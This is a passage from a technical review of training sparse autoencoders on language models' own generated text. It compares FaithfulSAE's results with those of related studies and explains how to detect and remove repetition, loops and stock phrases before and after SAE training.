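Cho and colleagues also tested how much information the reconstructions keep. They averaged the reconstructed activations over each text and trained a simple classifier on the result to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the grammaticality of sentences (CoLA) or the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The SAE trained on the model's own samples did best in 12 of 18 cases, including all six on CoLA. It would be expected to do best in about six of the 18 if the three kinds of text were equally good.

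The margins were small, however. Averaging the published scores over the six models gives:

| Task | Own samples | FineWeb | Pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| CoLA | 72.0% | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| Yelp | 89.6% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| All three | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.8% |

The count of wins doesn't reflect their margins. Some losses were large, such as 6.7 percentage points behind FineWeb on SST-2 with Gemma, and one of the wins on CoLA was by 0.01 points. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so a classifier that always answered "grammatical" would score about as well as most of these SAEs. The test uses the whole reconstruction, so it can't establish that individual latents are better.

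The effect on the language model's predictions is somewhat better evidence. Cho and colleagues spliced the SAEs into the models and measured the loss on five kinds of text. SAEs trained on the models' own samples raised the loss less than those trained on FineWeb, and their results varied less from one kind of text to another. SAEs trained on the Pile did about equally well, so the difference may be due more to a weakness of FineWeb than to an advantage of self-generated text.

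### "Fake features"

Cho and colleagues call a latent a "fake feature" if it fires on more than 10% of tokens in random token sequences. Random sequences mean nothing, so they take frequent firing as a sign that a latent misrepresents the model. The ratio was lower with self-generated text in five of seven models:

| Model | Own samples | Pile | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.114% | 0.118% | 0.159% |
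| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.031% | 0.045% | 0.060% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.190% | 0.293% | 0.271% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.415% | 0.534% | 0.549% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.543% | 0.567% | 0.600% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.387% | 0.387% | 0.380% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.466% | 0.446% | 0.436% |

These are percentages of all latents, so very few latents are involved. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE trained on the model's own samples had about 68 such latents out of 16,384, compared with 88 for the Pile and 90 for FineWeb. The two exceptions are the Pythia models, which were pretrained on the Pile. Self-generated text may therefore help only when the alternative is a poor match for the model's pretraining data.

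The ratio's name overstates what it measures. A TopK SAE must activate k latents on every token, including random ones, so the ratio mostly reflects whether the SAE uses the same few latents each time or many different ones. Using many different latents would bring the ratio to zero without making the SAE any more accurate on random text.

The measure also doesn't account for how often a latent fires on ordinary text. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens in any text is just a dense latent, and the 10% cut-off comes from work by Smith and colleagues on dense latents. Another latent might represent something real, such as how unpredictable the text is for the model. A latent that reflects a quirk of one dataset, such as a website's footer, would almost never reach 10% on random tokens, so the measure would miss the problem that motivated it. A lower ratio is still a slight improvement, because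 dense latents are hard to interpret.

### How varied the samples were

Cho and colleagues checked the samples by measuring how much of each model's vocabulary appeared anywhere in them and how much appeared as the first token of a document. They also used the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to compare the distribution of first tokens with the probabilities the model gives after the start-of-text token.

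| Model | Vocabulary used anywhere | Used as first token | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 99.8% | 21.5% | 0.26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 99.3% | 5.4% | 1.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 99.0% | 3.1% | 1.12 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 99.4% | 13.4% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.4% | 0.4% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.8% | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.1% | 9.2% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 10.3% | 0.11 |

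(Pythia 6.9B only generated text, about 58 million tokens, and had no SAE.)

High token coverage across all positions is weak evidence that the text is varied, because a token counts as covered if it appears once in 100 million tokens, and a rare word can appear in an otherwise ordinary document.

The first token matters more because it often determines what follows. For example, a document that begins with "import" is probably code. Gemma's samples began with only about 1,000 of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and Pythia 2.8B's began with about 1,600 different tokens. Documents of a kind that usually begins with some other token are therefore missing or rare in the samples.

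A low percentage isn't a fault in itself, because many tokens are word fragments that seldom begin a document. The KL divergence is more informative. A value of 1.05 means the model typically gives a first token a probability nearly three times its frequency in the samples. The factor is about nine for Gemma. Cho and colleagues consider values below 2 adequate, but the first tokens from Gemma and the two smaller Pythia models clearly don't follow those models' own distributions.

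The sampling settings may be responsible. Pythia 6.9B produced more than twice as many different first tokens as Pythia 1.4B from little more than half as much text, although both models were trained on the same data. In the instructions for the project's code, posted by seonglae, the name of an example file for Pythia 1.4B ends in "1.0_0.9", which might mean a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Top-p sampling at 0.9 draws only from the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability, so it would exclude rarer tokens at every step.

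The number of documents also limits variety. The Pythia 1.4B set on Hugging Face has about 312,000 rows. If each row is one document, the average length is about 320 tokens. A kind of document that the model writes once in 100,000 attempts would appear about three times, and one that it writes once in a million would have a 73% chance of being absent. A web sample with the same number of documents would have similar gaps, but it is easier to add web documents or to search for ones on a missing subject.

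### A better match or easier text?

An SAE may also score well because its text is easy to represent. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained the same BatchTopK design on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with three kinds of text, and tested each SAE on the kind it was trained on. Explained variance was 68.0% on web pages, 66.7% on mathematics and 71.6% on Python code. Python seems to be easier to reconstruct with 32 latents per token, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the best text for finding Llama's features. A good score from an SAE trained and tested on self-generated text would be equally hard to interpret.

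The swap between the two Pythia models is the best attempt to separate these explanations. Each model's SAEs agreed more when they trained on that model's own samples. With the other model's text, the ratio fell from 0.291 to 0.229 for Pythia 2.8B and from 0.715 to 0.689 for Pythia 1.4B. If the smaller model's samples were simply easier, SAEs on both models should have agreed more when they trained on them, so the result supports the idea that the match between model and text matters.

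But the instruction datasets complicate this conclusion. SAEs on Pythia 1.4B agreed less when trained on text from Pythia 2.8B than when trained on Alpaca or Open-Instruct. The two Pythia models learned from the same data, so text from the 2.8B model should be far closer to the 1.4B model's distribution than instructions are. If closeness were the main cause of agreement, the SAEs would agree more on the Pythia 2.8B text. With one pair of seeds per setting, the swap is suggestive at best.

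Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made a similar change in a related tool. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. It is trained partly to predict the text before or after the activations it receives. Replacing FineWeb with the studied model's own reasoning in this part of training raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274 over three seeds, a gain Bauer and colleagues call modest. A better set of questions and answers raised it to 0.310. Because the swap also replaced web pages with reasoning, the gain from it might come from the subject matter rather than from the model having written the text.

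There is also evidence that a model's samples leave out some of what the model has learned. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two models only on their own output. After five rounds, Pythia-160M's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of a control trained on real text, and the ratio for Gemma-2-2B was 1.46. Errors accumulate in this setup because each round starts from the previous model's output, so a single set of samples for an SAE should be much less distorted.

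Gupte and colleagues also fine-tuned the original SAEs on each new model, which mostly restored reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all the latents recovered, but those that used only the best one to five remained worse than in the control. Reconstruction can therefore recover while single latents stay less useful, although this experiment changed the language model and so didn't test training an SAE on generated text. Cho and colleagues didn't examine whether people could interpret their latents.

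A more decisive experiment would train SAEs for Pythia on the Pile and on the model's own samples, with the same number of distinct tokens and at least five seeds each. Scoring every SAE on both texts would show whether a good score comes from the SAE or from easier text, and blind ratings of the latents would test whether the features are better. There seems to be no published replication of *FaithfulSAE* yet.

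### Later uses of generated text

Researchers have since used generated text mainly to study the model's own behaviour. They usually supply prompts and mix the replies with ordinary text. *Do Llms Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) took half of its activations from SlimPajama and half from safety-related prompts with the target model's own responses. It trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and gave each sample its own context window. Every batch contained equal numbers of activations from the base and chat versions of the model, so that one dictionary would work for both.

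The same approach works outside text. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained SAEs on activations recorded while robot-control models carried out tasks, with 50 attempts at each task. The model's own behaviour is the obvious source of data for these models, as Cho and colleagues anticipated.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought, or trace, before they answer. Ordinary web pages contain little such text, so the case for training on model-written text is stronger for these models. However, the traces used are often not strictly the model's own.

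Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained a standard SAE with 65,536 latents on a billion tokens, half from LMSYS-Chat-1M and half from traces written by DeepSeek-R1 rather than by the Llama model. They looked for latents that were most active around words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", and judged 46 of the top 200 to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

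To find out where these latents came from, the researchers trained an SAE on the base model with SlimPajama, then changed the model, the text or both, fine-tuning the SAE at each step. They counted a latent as present if any of the SAE's decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 latents present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | SlimPajama | 0% |
| Reasoning | SlimPajama | 0% |
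| Base | Traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Traces, after changing the text first | 60% |
| Reasoning | Traces, after changing the model first | 51% |

Even on the reasoning model, an SAE trained on ordinary text missed all 46 latents. This is the clearest evidence in this area that the choice of training text matters. But the 46 latents came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model and traces, so the last two rows also match the original conditions most closely. A control group of latents unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the increase comes from that similarity alone.

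Amplifying some of these latents lengthened the traces and sometimes improved the answers. The largest gain was on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where the best of the ten latents tested raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more correct answers out of 30.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to using a model's own traces. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model, also fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, on about 103,000 mathematics problems. They trained one TopK SAE on 108 million tokens with reasoning and another on 65 million tokens without it. The sequences with reasoning were 1,024 tokens long, or about one per problem. Galichin and colleagues' traces on a standard set of mathematics problems averaged about 3,900 tokens. If the lengths are similar here, the first SAE trained mostly on the beginnings of traces and on little of the later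 checking.

Cheng and colleagues found that the most active latents reached higher peaks with reasoning than without, and concluded that the model works differently in the two modes. However, each mode had its own SAE, and given the batch sizes and numbers of passes, the SAE trained on text without reasoning had about 3.6 times as many updates. Applying one SAE to both modes would be a fairer comparison.

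Traces also have unusual regularities. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 itself, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire found that the active latents changed markedly between the prompt, the trace and the final answer. Tokens with abnormally strong activations appeared near the end of the opening phrase instead of at the start, so dropping only the first token of each text would miss them.

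Some SAEs for reasoning models are trained without reasoning traces. The Hugging Face user daMS2005 trained the SAEs in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* on public pretraining text and instruction data, with about 20 million activations per layer. Given the results of Galichin and colleagues, such SAEs may well lack latents specific to reasoning.

Even with the right text, a latent that fires on reasoning may only detect its vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose latents that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the latents. For the remaining latents they examined, a language model could write unrelated text that activated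 the latent, or paraphrase the reasoning so that the latent stopped firing. None met their criteria for a true reasoning feature.

They attribute this partly to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a reasoning activation has a component of magnitude 1 for the word "wait" and another of magnitude 1 for the reasoning itself, spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. With λ = 0.4, a standard SAE sets anything below 0.2 to zero, so it keeps the word's component at 0.8 and discards nearly all of the reasoning component. Training on more traces wouldn't change this. If almost every trace opens the same way, the SAE is even more likely to learn the phrase.

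### Generating a training set

Generating text is slower than reading it because the model has to write one token at a time. To save time, the training code can copy activations while the model writes, which avoids a second pass over the text, and it can use each activation several times. On web text, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found that SAEs with about 16,000 latents needed only 20 million to 40 million distinct activations in a run of 640 million to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. SAEs with 64,000 latents needed 80 million to 160 million.

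These savings may not apply to generated text, and the experiment didn't measure whether different seeds produce the same latents. If the samples are too uniform, more varied documents will help more than more passes over the same text.

Cho and colleagues suggest raising the sampling temperature or choosing first tokens evenly instead of by probability. Either would widen the range of documents, but the text would no longer follow the model's own distribution, which was the reason for generating it. For a chat or reasoning model, using varied real prompts avoids much of this problem, because the prompts add variety while the model still writes the replies. Mixing in ordinary text adds the kinds of text the model reads but seldom writes. Checking the samples for loops, in which the model keeps repeating the same phrase, is also worthwhile before training on them.

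## Finding and preventing repetition in generated text

Text written by a language model tends to be more repetitive than human text. A passage may repeat in a loop within one document, many documents may be near copies of each other, and otherwise different documents may share stock phrases. An SAE trained on such text repeatedly gets nearly the same activations and will probably devote latents to them. No published study seems to isolate this effect by training SAEs on the same generated text with and without its repetition, so the expected damage is an inference from the SAE's loss and from related experiments. Checking for repetition is still worthwhile because it takes far less compute than training SAEs on dozens of layers.

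### Loops within one document

Looping depends strongly on the temperature T, a setting that controls how much sampling favours likely tokens. The sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens more, and at T = 0 the program always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding).

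*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) drew wide attention to repetition in generated text. In its examples, a search for high-probability text got stuck in a loop, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 also became repetitive. The paper proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 43% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

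Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a model is usually more likely to write a sentence if it has already appeared once, and that the effect may be stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with. The training text matters too. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found a strong correlation across five datasets between repetition in the training text and in the generated text. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on text-recognition models, reviews this literature and concludes that the sampling method isn't the only cause of repetition.

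Newer instruction-tuned models loop much less, but small reasoning models still loop often. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) drew 20 responses to each of about 60 competition mathematics problems at several temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned from.

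Pipis and colleagues attribute that difference to imperfect learning. Suppose the larger model takes a useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the smaller model can't distinguish the useful step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the smaller models still produced longer responses than the larger ones, which suggests the underlying errors remained.

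A few looping documents can make up a disproportionate share of a training set's tokens, because they often continue until they reach the length limit. If 2% of documents loop and run to 2,048 tokens while the rest average 320, the looping documents contain about 12% of all tokens.

### Near copies and stock phrases

A low temperature also makes separate documents more alike. Suppose a document begins with ten choices between two words, with probabilities of 60% and 40% each time. At T = 1, the most likely opening appears in 0.6% of documents. At T = 0.5, the 60% probability rises to 69%, and the same opening appears in 2.5% of documents. At T = 0, it appears in all of them, and a thousand greedy samples from one prompt are identical.

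Answers to the same prompt can be similar even at a temperature of 1. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. They converted the responses to embeddings, vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while random pairs from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some phrases recurred word for word, even in responses from different models.

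*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Among pairs of responses that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The original same-question pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so answering the same question doesn't explain all of the similarity. In the re-evaluation, changing the prompt also reliably made responses more varied.

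A thousand answers to one question activate the features for its subject a thousand times, even if the answers contain different ideas. Adding new prompts is therefore likely to help SAE training more than sampling more answers to the old ones.

Stock phrases can recur even when the prompts differ. Paech, Roush and colleagues (*Antislop*, 2025) generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each of several models and divided each phrase's frequency by its frequency in human text. In Gemma 3 12B's stories, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with small words such as "against" left out) was 1,192 times as common.

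A phrase can have a very high ratio and still be rare. If a name accounts for one word in a billion in human text, 85,513 times that rate is only about 0.009% of words. The ratio is useful for finding candidates, but a phrase's share of all tokens matters more for SAE training.

Some stock phrases come from a small part of the model's training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes output less diverse than supervised fine-tuning does. Chat models are therefore probably more prone to stock phrases than base models.

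Sampling methods that block loops don't solve this problem. Paech and colleagues point out that a sampler that blocks sequences already present in the current text can't detect a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand documents. Ready-made lists of suspicious phrases aren't reliable either. *SlopBench* (2026) scores 16 classes of supposedly typical AI expressions. The median model used six of these classes, including three of the best known, no more often than people did in any domain tested.

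With varied source material, generated documents can be nearly as distinct from one another as real ones. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to write a new document related to a given one, and started each from a randomly chosen real document. Near-duplicates made up 0.8% of a million generated documents and 0.7% of a million real ones. Repetition within documents was more common in the generated text. A language model judged 3.9% to 4.3% of generated documents too repetitive, compared with 1.8% of real ones.

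*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports only 1,729 near-duplicates among 159.6 million generated science and mathematics documents. However, its check used 60-grams, so it would probably miss documents that share a structure but use different words.

### Latents that respond to repetition

Language models represent repetition internally, so a latent that responds to it isn't necessarily an artefact of bad training text. For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team collected responses in which a model had fallen into an endless loop. They compared each latent's activation on the first and last occurrence of the same token, so differences between tokens couldn't explain the result. Some latents' activations rose sharply when the loop began and stayed high, but were near zero in ordinary responses.

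Suppressing these latents in Qwen3-8B reduced repetition, and amplifying them made normal responses repetitive. The latents were also active when the model repeated a user's request as instructed or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question, so they seem to represent repetition in general, including useful copying. The SAEs learned them from Qwen's pretraining data, so an SAE doesn't need a training set full of generated loops to learn such latents.

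Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used published SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to look for repetition features. They chose the two layers of each model that contributed most to predicting a repeated token, and amplified the latents there one at a time. If the resulting text scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words, they called the latent a repetition feature.

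At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying all the repetition features raised the score on list-making prompts from 0.28 to 0.62. Amplifying the same number of other latents raised it only to 0.29, and suppressing the repetition features lowered it to 0.19.

Yao and colleagues selected latents that cause repetition when amplified, which partly explains the increase. The features that recurred across several sets of questions concerned names, time and mathematics. Amplifying a latent for names may make the model write names over and over, even if the latent doesn't represent repetition. The Qwen Team's method is more convincing for finding a latent that does represent repetition, because it starts from loops that arose without any intervention.

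### How repetition changes the loss

The SAE's training loss is an average over tokens, so a phrase that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that occurs once. If the preceding text is also identical, the language model produces the same activations each time, and the extra copies add no information. Repeated text takes up a larger share of the loss unless the whole training set is repeated evenly, which wouldn't change the best solution.

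This can affect the dictionary. For example, a standard SAE with λ = 0.2 might already have a separate latent for each of two orthogonal features of magnitude 1. The features always occur together in a repeated phrase, but they also occur separately elsewhere. As shown earlier, a latent for a feature of magnitude g leaves a combined error and penalty of λg − λ²/4.

With two separate latents, the loss on each phrase token is

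2 × (0.2 × 1 − 0.01) = 0.38

A single merged latent points halfway between the two features. Their sum has length √2, so the loss is

0.2 × √2 − 0.01 = 0.273

The merged latent lowers the training loss by 0.107 per phrase token, mostly because the L1 penalty is smaller for one activation of about 1.3 than for two of 0.9 each.

Suppose the SAE instead used the spare latent for a different feature of magnitude 1 that has no latent yet. This would cut the loss from 1 to 0.19 each time that feature occurs, a saving of 0.81. If the repeated phrase fills 1% of tokens, the merged latent lowers the average loss by 0.00107. The latent for the missing feature lowers it by as much only if the feature occurs on at least 0.00107 / 0.81, or about 0.13%, of tokens. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' study, so it would be on the borderline.

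The same calculation gives a rough threshold for other kinds of repetition, assuming that the two features are active on every repeated token:

| Repeated text | Share of tokens | A merged latent saves more than one for a feature rarer than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stock name at the rate worked out above | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| A two-token opening in every 3,900-token trace | 0.05% | 0.007% |
| A phrase that fills 1% of the text | 1% | 0.13% |
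| A ten-token opening in every 320-token document | 3.1% | 0.4% |

So a long opening shared by short documents is a much bigger problem than a single overused name.

The calculation assumes that the encoder can activate the merged latent only on the phrase and keep the two separate latents off there. A ReLU encoder can do this in this simple case because the encoder row for the first feature can subtract the second, so its latent is active when the first feature occurs alone but not when both occur. This is the same problem as feature absorption. Noise and varying magnitudes would make the separation harder in a real model and probably reduce the saving.

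Real tokens, however, have more than two active features. Merging ten features of magnitude 1 would save about 1.28 per token, twelve times as much as merging two. But each token of a phrase has its own combination of features, so one merged latent would probably cover only part of the phrase.

Changing the SAE design doesn't clearly remove the problem. A gated SAE has the same total loss as a standard one in this example, but its decoder gets no gradient from the penalty, which may make training less likely to find the merged direction. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but a merged latent takes up one of the k places instead of two, so another latent can use the free place to reduce the error.

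*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence of feature merging in very small models. The training examples combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, much as an object has a shape and a colour. Standard SAEs learned the combinations instead of the four features, and the problem largely persisted even when 75% of examples contained only one feature.

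This setup favours merging unusually strongly, because the four combinations need no more latents than the four separate features. With many shapes and colours, each combination would be rare, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the separate features. They leave open what happens if two particular features nearly always occur together, which is the case when a phrase is repeated across thousands of documents.

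### What is measured and what is inferred

Each expected distortion has some support, but in every case the link to repetition in generated text is an inference.

| Expected distortion | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged or phrase-specific latents | SAEs learned combined features in toy models | Repeated phrases cause the same problem in generated text |
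| Missing rare features | SAEs trained on other kinds of text lacked clear latents for refusal or reasoning | Repetition alone can displace rare features |
| Repetition latents that are too prominent | Such latents exist in Qwen3 and affect its output | Loops in the training text make them more numerous or more active |
| Flattering scores | SAEs usually score better on the kind of text they were trained on | Repetition adds to this advantage |
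| Readable latents that reflect only the text | SAEs on untrained models got similar automated scores | Repeated phrases produce many such latents |

An SAE may learn rare features poorly even when it has room for them, because they occur in too few training batches. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained a toy network with 20 dimensions for 20 features, each absent 99% of the time. About 82% of the features seemed to overlap with others after 1,500 training steps, but every feature had its own direction after 8,000. The network wasn't an SAE, but SAE latents also learn only from tokens on which they are active. If copies make up 30% of a fixed number of training tokens, the SAE gets 30% fewer examples of everything else.

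Loops could similarly make repetition latents too prominent. In the earlier example, where looping documents contained 12% of all tokens, a repetition latent might be active on more than a tenth of the training text. The SAE might also split it into several latents for different kinds of loop. Someone exploring that dictionary could easily conclude that repetition is more central to the model than it is.

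Test scores can be misleadingly high because near copies of a document may end up in both the training set and the test set. The SAE is then tested on reconstructing text it was effectively trained on. Even without near copies, test text from the same generator contains the same stock phrases as the training text.

Readable latents aren't enough to rule out these problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, using the same kind of ordinary text for both. Automated interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models.

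The random models hadn't learned anything, but they still gave each token a consistent starting vector and processed it consistently. When Heap and colleagues replaced the starting vectors with fresh random noise at every occurrence, the scores fell sharply. So regularities in the text, carried through the network, were enough to produce latents that looked interpretable.

One difference was that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly stayed specific to one token or a few. A phrase repeated verbatim thousands of times is an even stronger regularity than a single token, so a high interpretability score for its latent is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

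### Checking the text before training

Removing exact copies should come first. This involves standardising capitals and spacing, computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each document and keeping one document per hash. For chat data, the hash should cover the prompt and reply together, as it does in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data. Hashing only the prompts would throw away different answers to the same question.

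Finding near copies requires a measure of similarity, usually Jaccard similarity, which is the number of n-grams that two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair among 300,000 documents would take about 45 billion comparisons, so most tools use MinHash. It applies a hash function to every n-gram in a document and keeps the smallest value. The probability that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity.

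With 128 hash functions in 16 groups of 8, a program can limit its comparisons to pairs of documents that match on all 8 values in at least one group. This finds 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.85 but only 6% of those with 0.5. CuratorKIT uses sequences of three characters by default. For long documents, sequences of about five words are probably better, because any two long English texts share many three-letter sequences.

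MinHash misses paraphrased documents, but embeddings can find many of them. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of a large language model, reports that removing the most similar 10% to 20% of its generated instruction data did not harm the model's core abilities. It is unknown whether SAE training data can be cut in the same way without harming the SAE.

*xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) mentions studies in which aggressive deduplication made language models worse, probably because the natural frequency of documents carries useful information. Deduplication lets developers choose how much repetition to keep, as *K2-V2* (2025) points out, and the right amount for an SAE depends on its purpose. If a chat model begins most replies with the same sentence, an SAE for monitoring that model should reconstruct the sentence well, so some copies should stay in the training data.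 An SAE for finding as many different features as possible needs fewer copies.

The next step is to look for loops within each document. The repeated n-gram share is 1 minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams. A 300-token document made of one ten-token sentence repeated 30 times has 297 four-grams but only 10 distinct ones, so the share is 97%. The compression ratio, which is the file's original size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, also catches longer patterns. Both measures depend on length, so it is best to compare documents of similar length. *MetaSynth* (2025), for example, limited generated documents to 400 words before comparing their n-gram diversity.

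Yao and colleagues compared several measures of repetition on text they had deliberately made repetitive. Measures based on repeated n-grams distinguished this text from normal text much better than a sentence similarity score did. The researchers preferred single words because longer n-grams gave normal text scores too close to zero for their later analysis. Four-grams or longer are better for finding loops, where a score near zero on normal text is an advantage.

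Pipis and colleagues' test looks for a 30-gram that appears at least 20 times, which works well for long reasoning traces. In a 320-token document, it can detect a loop only if the repeated passage is at most about 15 tokens long, so shorter documents need a lower cut-off. Tables, songs and code repeat legitimately, and comparing them with human text of the same kind can show how much repetition is normal. Cutting a document shortly after its loop begins keeps the useful part and gives the SAE a few examples of repetition.

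Phrases shared between otherwise different documents need a separate count. Listing the ten-grams that appear in the most documents takes little time and should reveal shared openings, endings and disclaimers. The toy calculation suggests dealing first with phrases that make up more than about 0.1% of tokens. One can remove such a phrase from most documents, or run the model on the full text and drop the phrase's activations from SAE training. The second method leaves the activations on later tokens unchanged, because the phrase is still in the model's input.

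After this cleaning, the remaining text may be too small or too narrow, and generating more with the same settings would bring back the same patterns. The prompts should be changed first. Changing the temperature helps with loops, but Jiang and colleagues found that sampling at a temperature of 2, with very unlikely tokens excluded, still left 61% of response pairs with a similarity above 0.8. For base models, short passages from different real documents can be used as prompts. The narrow coverage of first tokens in *FaithfulSAE* is a reason to check that a few openings don't dominate.

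Mixing in human text helps with subjects and styles that the model rarely writes, but it only dilutes repetition. With equal amounts of human and generated text, a phrase that filled 1% of the generated tokens fills 0.5% of the mixture, and the threshold for outweighing a rare feature falls only from 0.13% to 0.07%. Reducing a thousand copies to one would lower that threshold roughly a thousandfold, so deduplication should come before mixing. No study has established the best proportion of human text.

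### Checking the SAE after training

Every SAE should be scored on every kind of text, including text from outside its training set. *FaithfulSAE*, by Cho and colleagues, does this with five collections but doesn't separate the effect of repetition from other differences between the collections. The test set should contain no near copies of training documents. The simplest way to ensure this is to group similar documents before splitting the data and keep each group on one side of the split.

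L0 is worth recording alongside the reconstruction error. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues found in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) that unfamiliar text often raised the error and activated more latents in standard SAEs. In a small model trained only on clean stories, a typo in every word increased the number of different latents active over a text by nearly 30%. L0 is fixed in a TopK SAE, so it can't show this effect.

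The examples that activate a latent most strongly can show whether it depends on one repeated source. For a sample of latents, one can count the different prompts, documents and phrases among each latent's top 50 examples. If nearly all contain the same sentence, the latent may be specific to that phrase. One can test this by checking whether the latent also activates on new sentences that express its apparent meaning in other words. Automated interpretability also needs deduplicated examples, since an explainer given 20 copies of one sentence can easily predict the latent's activation on another copy.

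The most decisive check is to retrain the SAE on a deduplicated copy of the text. The two SAEs should have the same design, starting weights, number of training steps and total number of tokens. Deduplication shortens the text, so matching the token count may require generating more documents and deduplicating those too. Without this match, a difference between the SAEs could come from the amount of data instead of the repetition.

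The following table uses invented numbers to show what a problem might look like. The first three result columns give the increase in the language model's loss, and the last gives the number of latents, out of 200 inspected, whose top examples nearly all contain one phrase.

| SAE trained on (invented example) | Original generated text | Deduplicated generated text | Web pages | Phrase-specific latents |
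| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original generated text | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 31 |
| Deduplicated generated text | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Half deduplicated, half web pages | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 5 |

The first SAE scores best on the original text, but it does worse on the other two kinds of text and has five times as many phrase-specific latents as the second, so its good score depends largely on repetition. Adding web pages mostly improves the result on web pages. In this example, deduplication has already removed most of the phrase-specific latents.

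The shared-feature ratio can measure how much the dictionary changed, but it needs a baseline because different seeds produce different latents even on the same text. Suppose two SAEs trained on the deduplicated text with different seeds share 40% of their latents. If an SAE trained on the original text with a third seed shares 38% with each of them, repetition has probably had little effect on the dictionary. A ratio of 20% would suggest a substantial effect. The latents that appear in both deduplicated runs but not in the run on the original text are the best candidates for features that repetition displaced.

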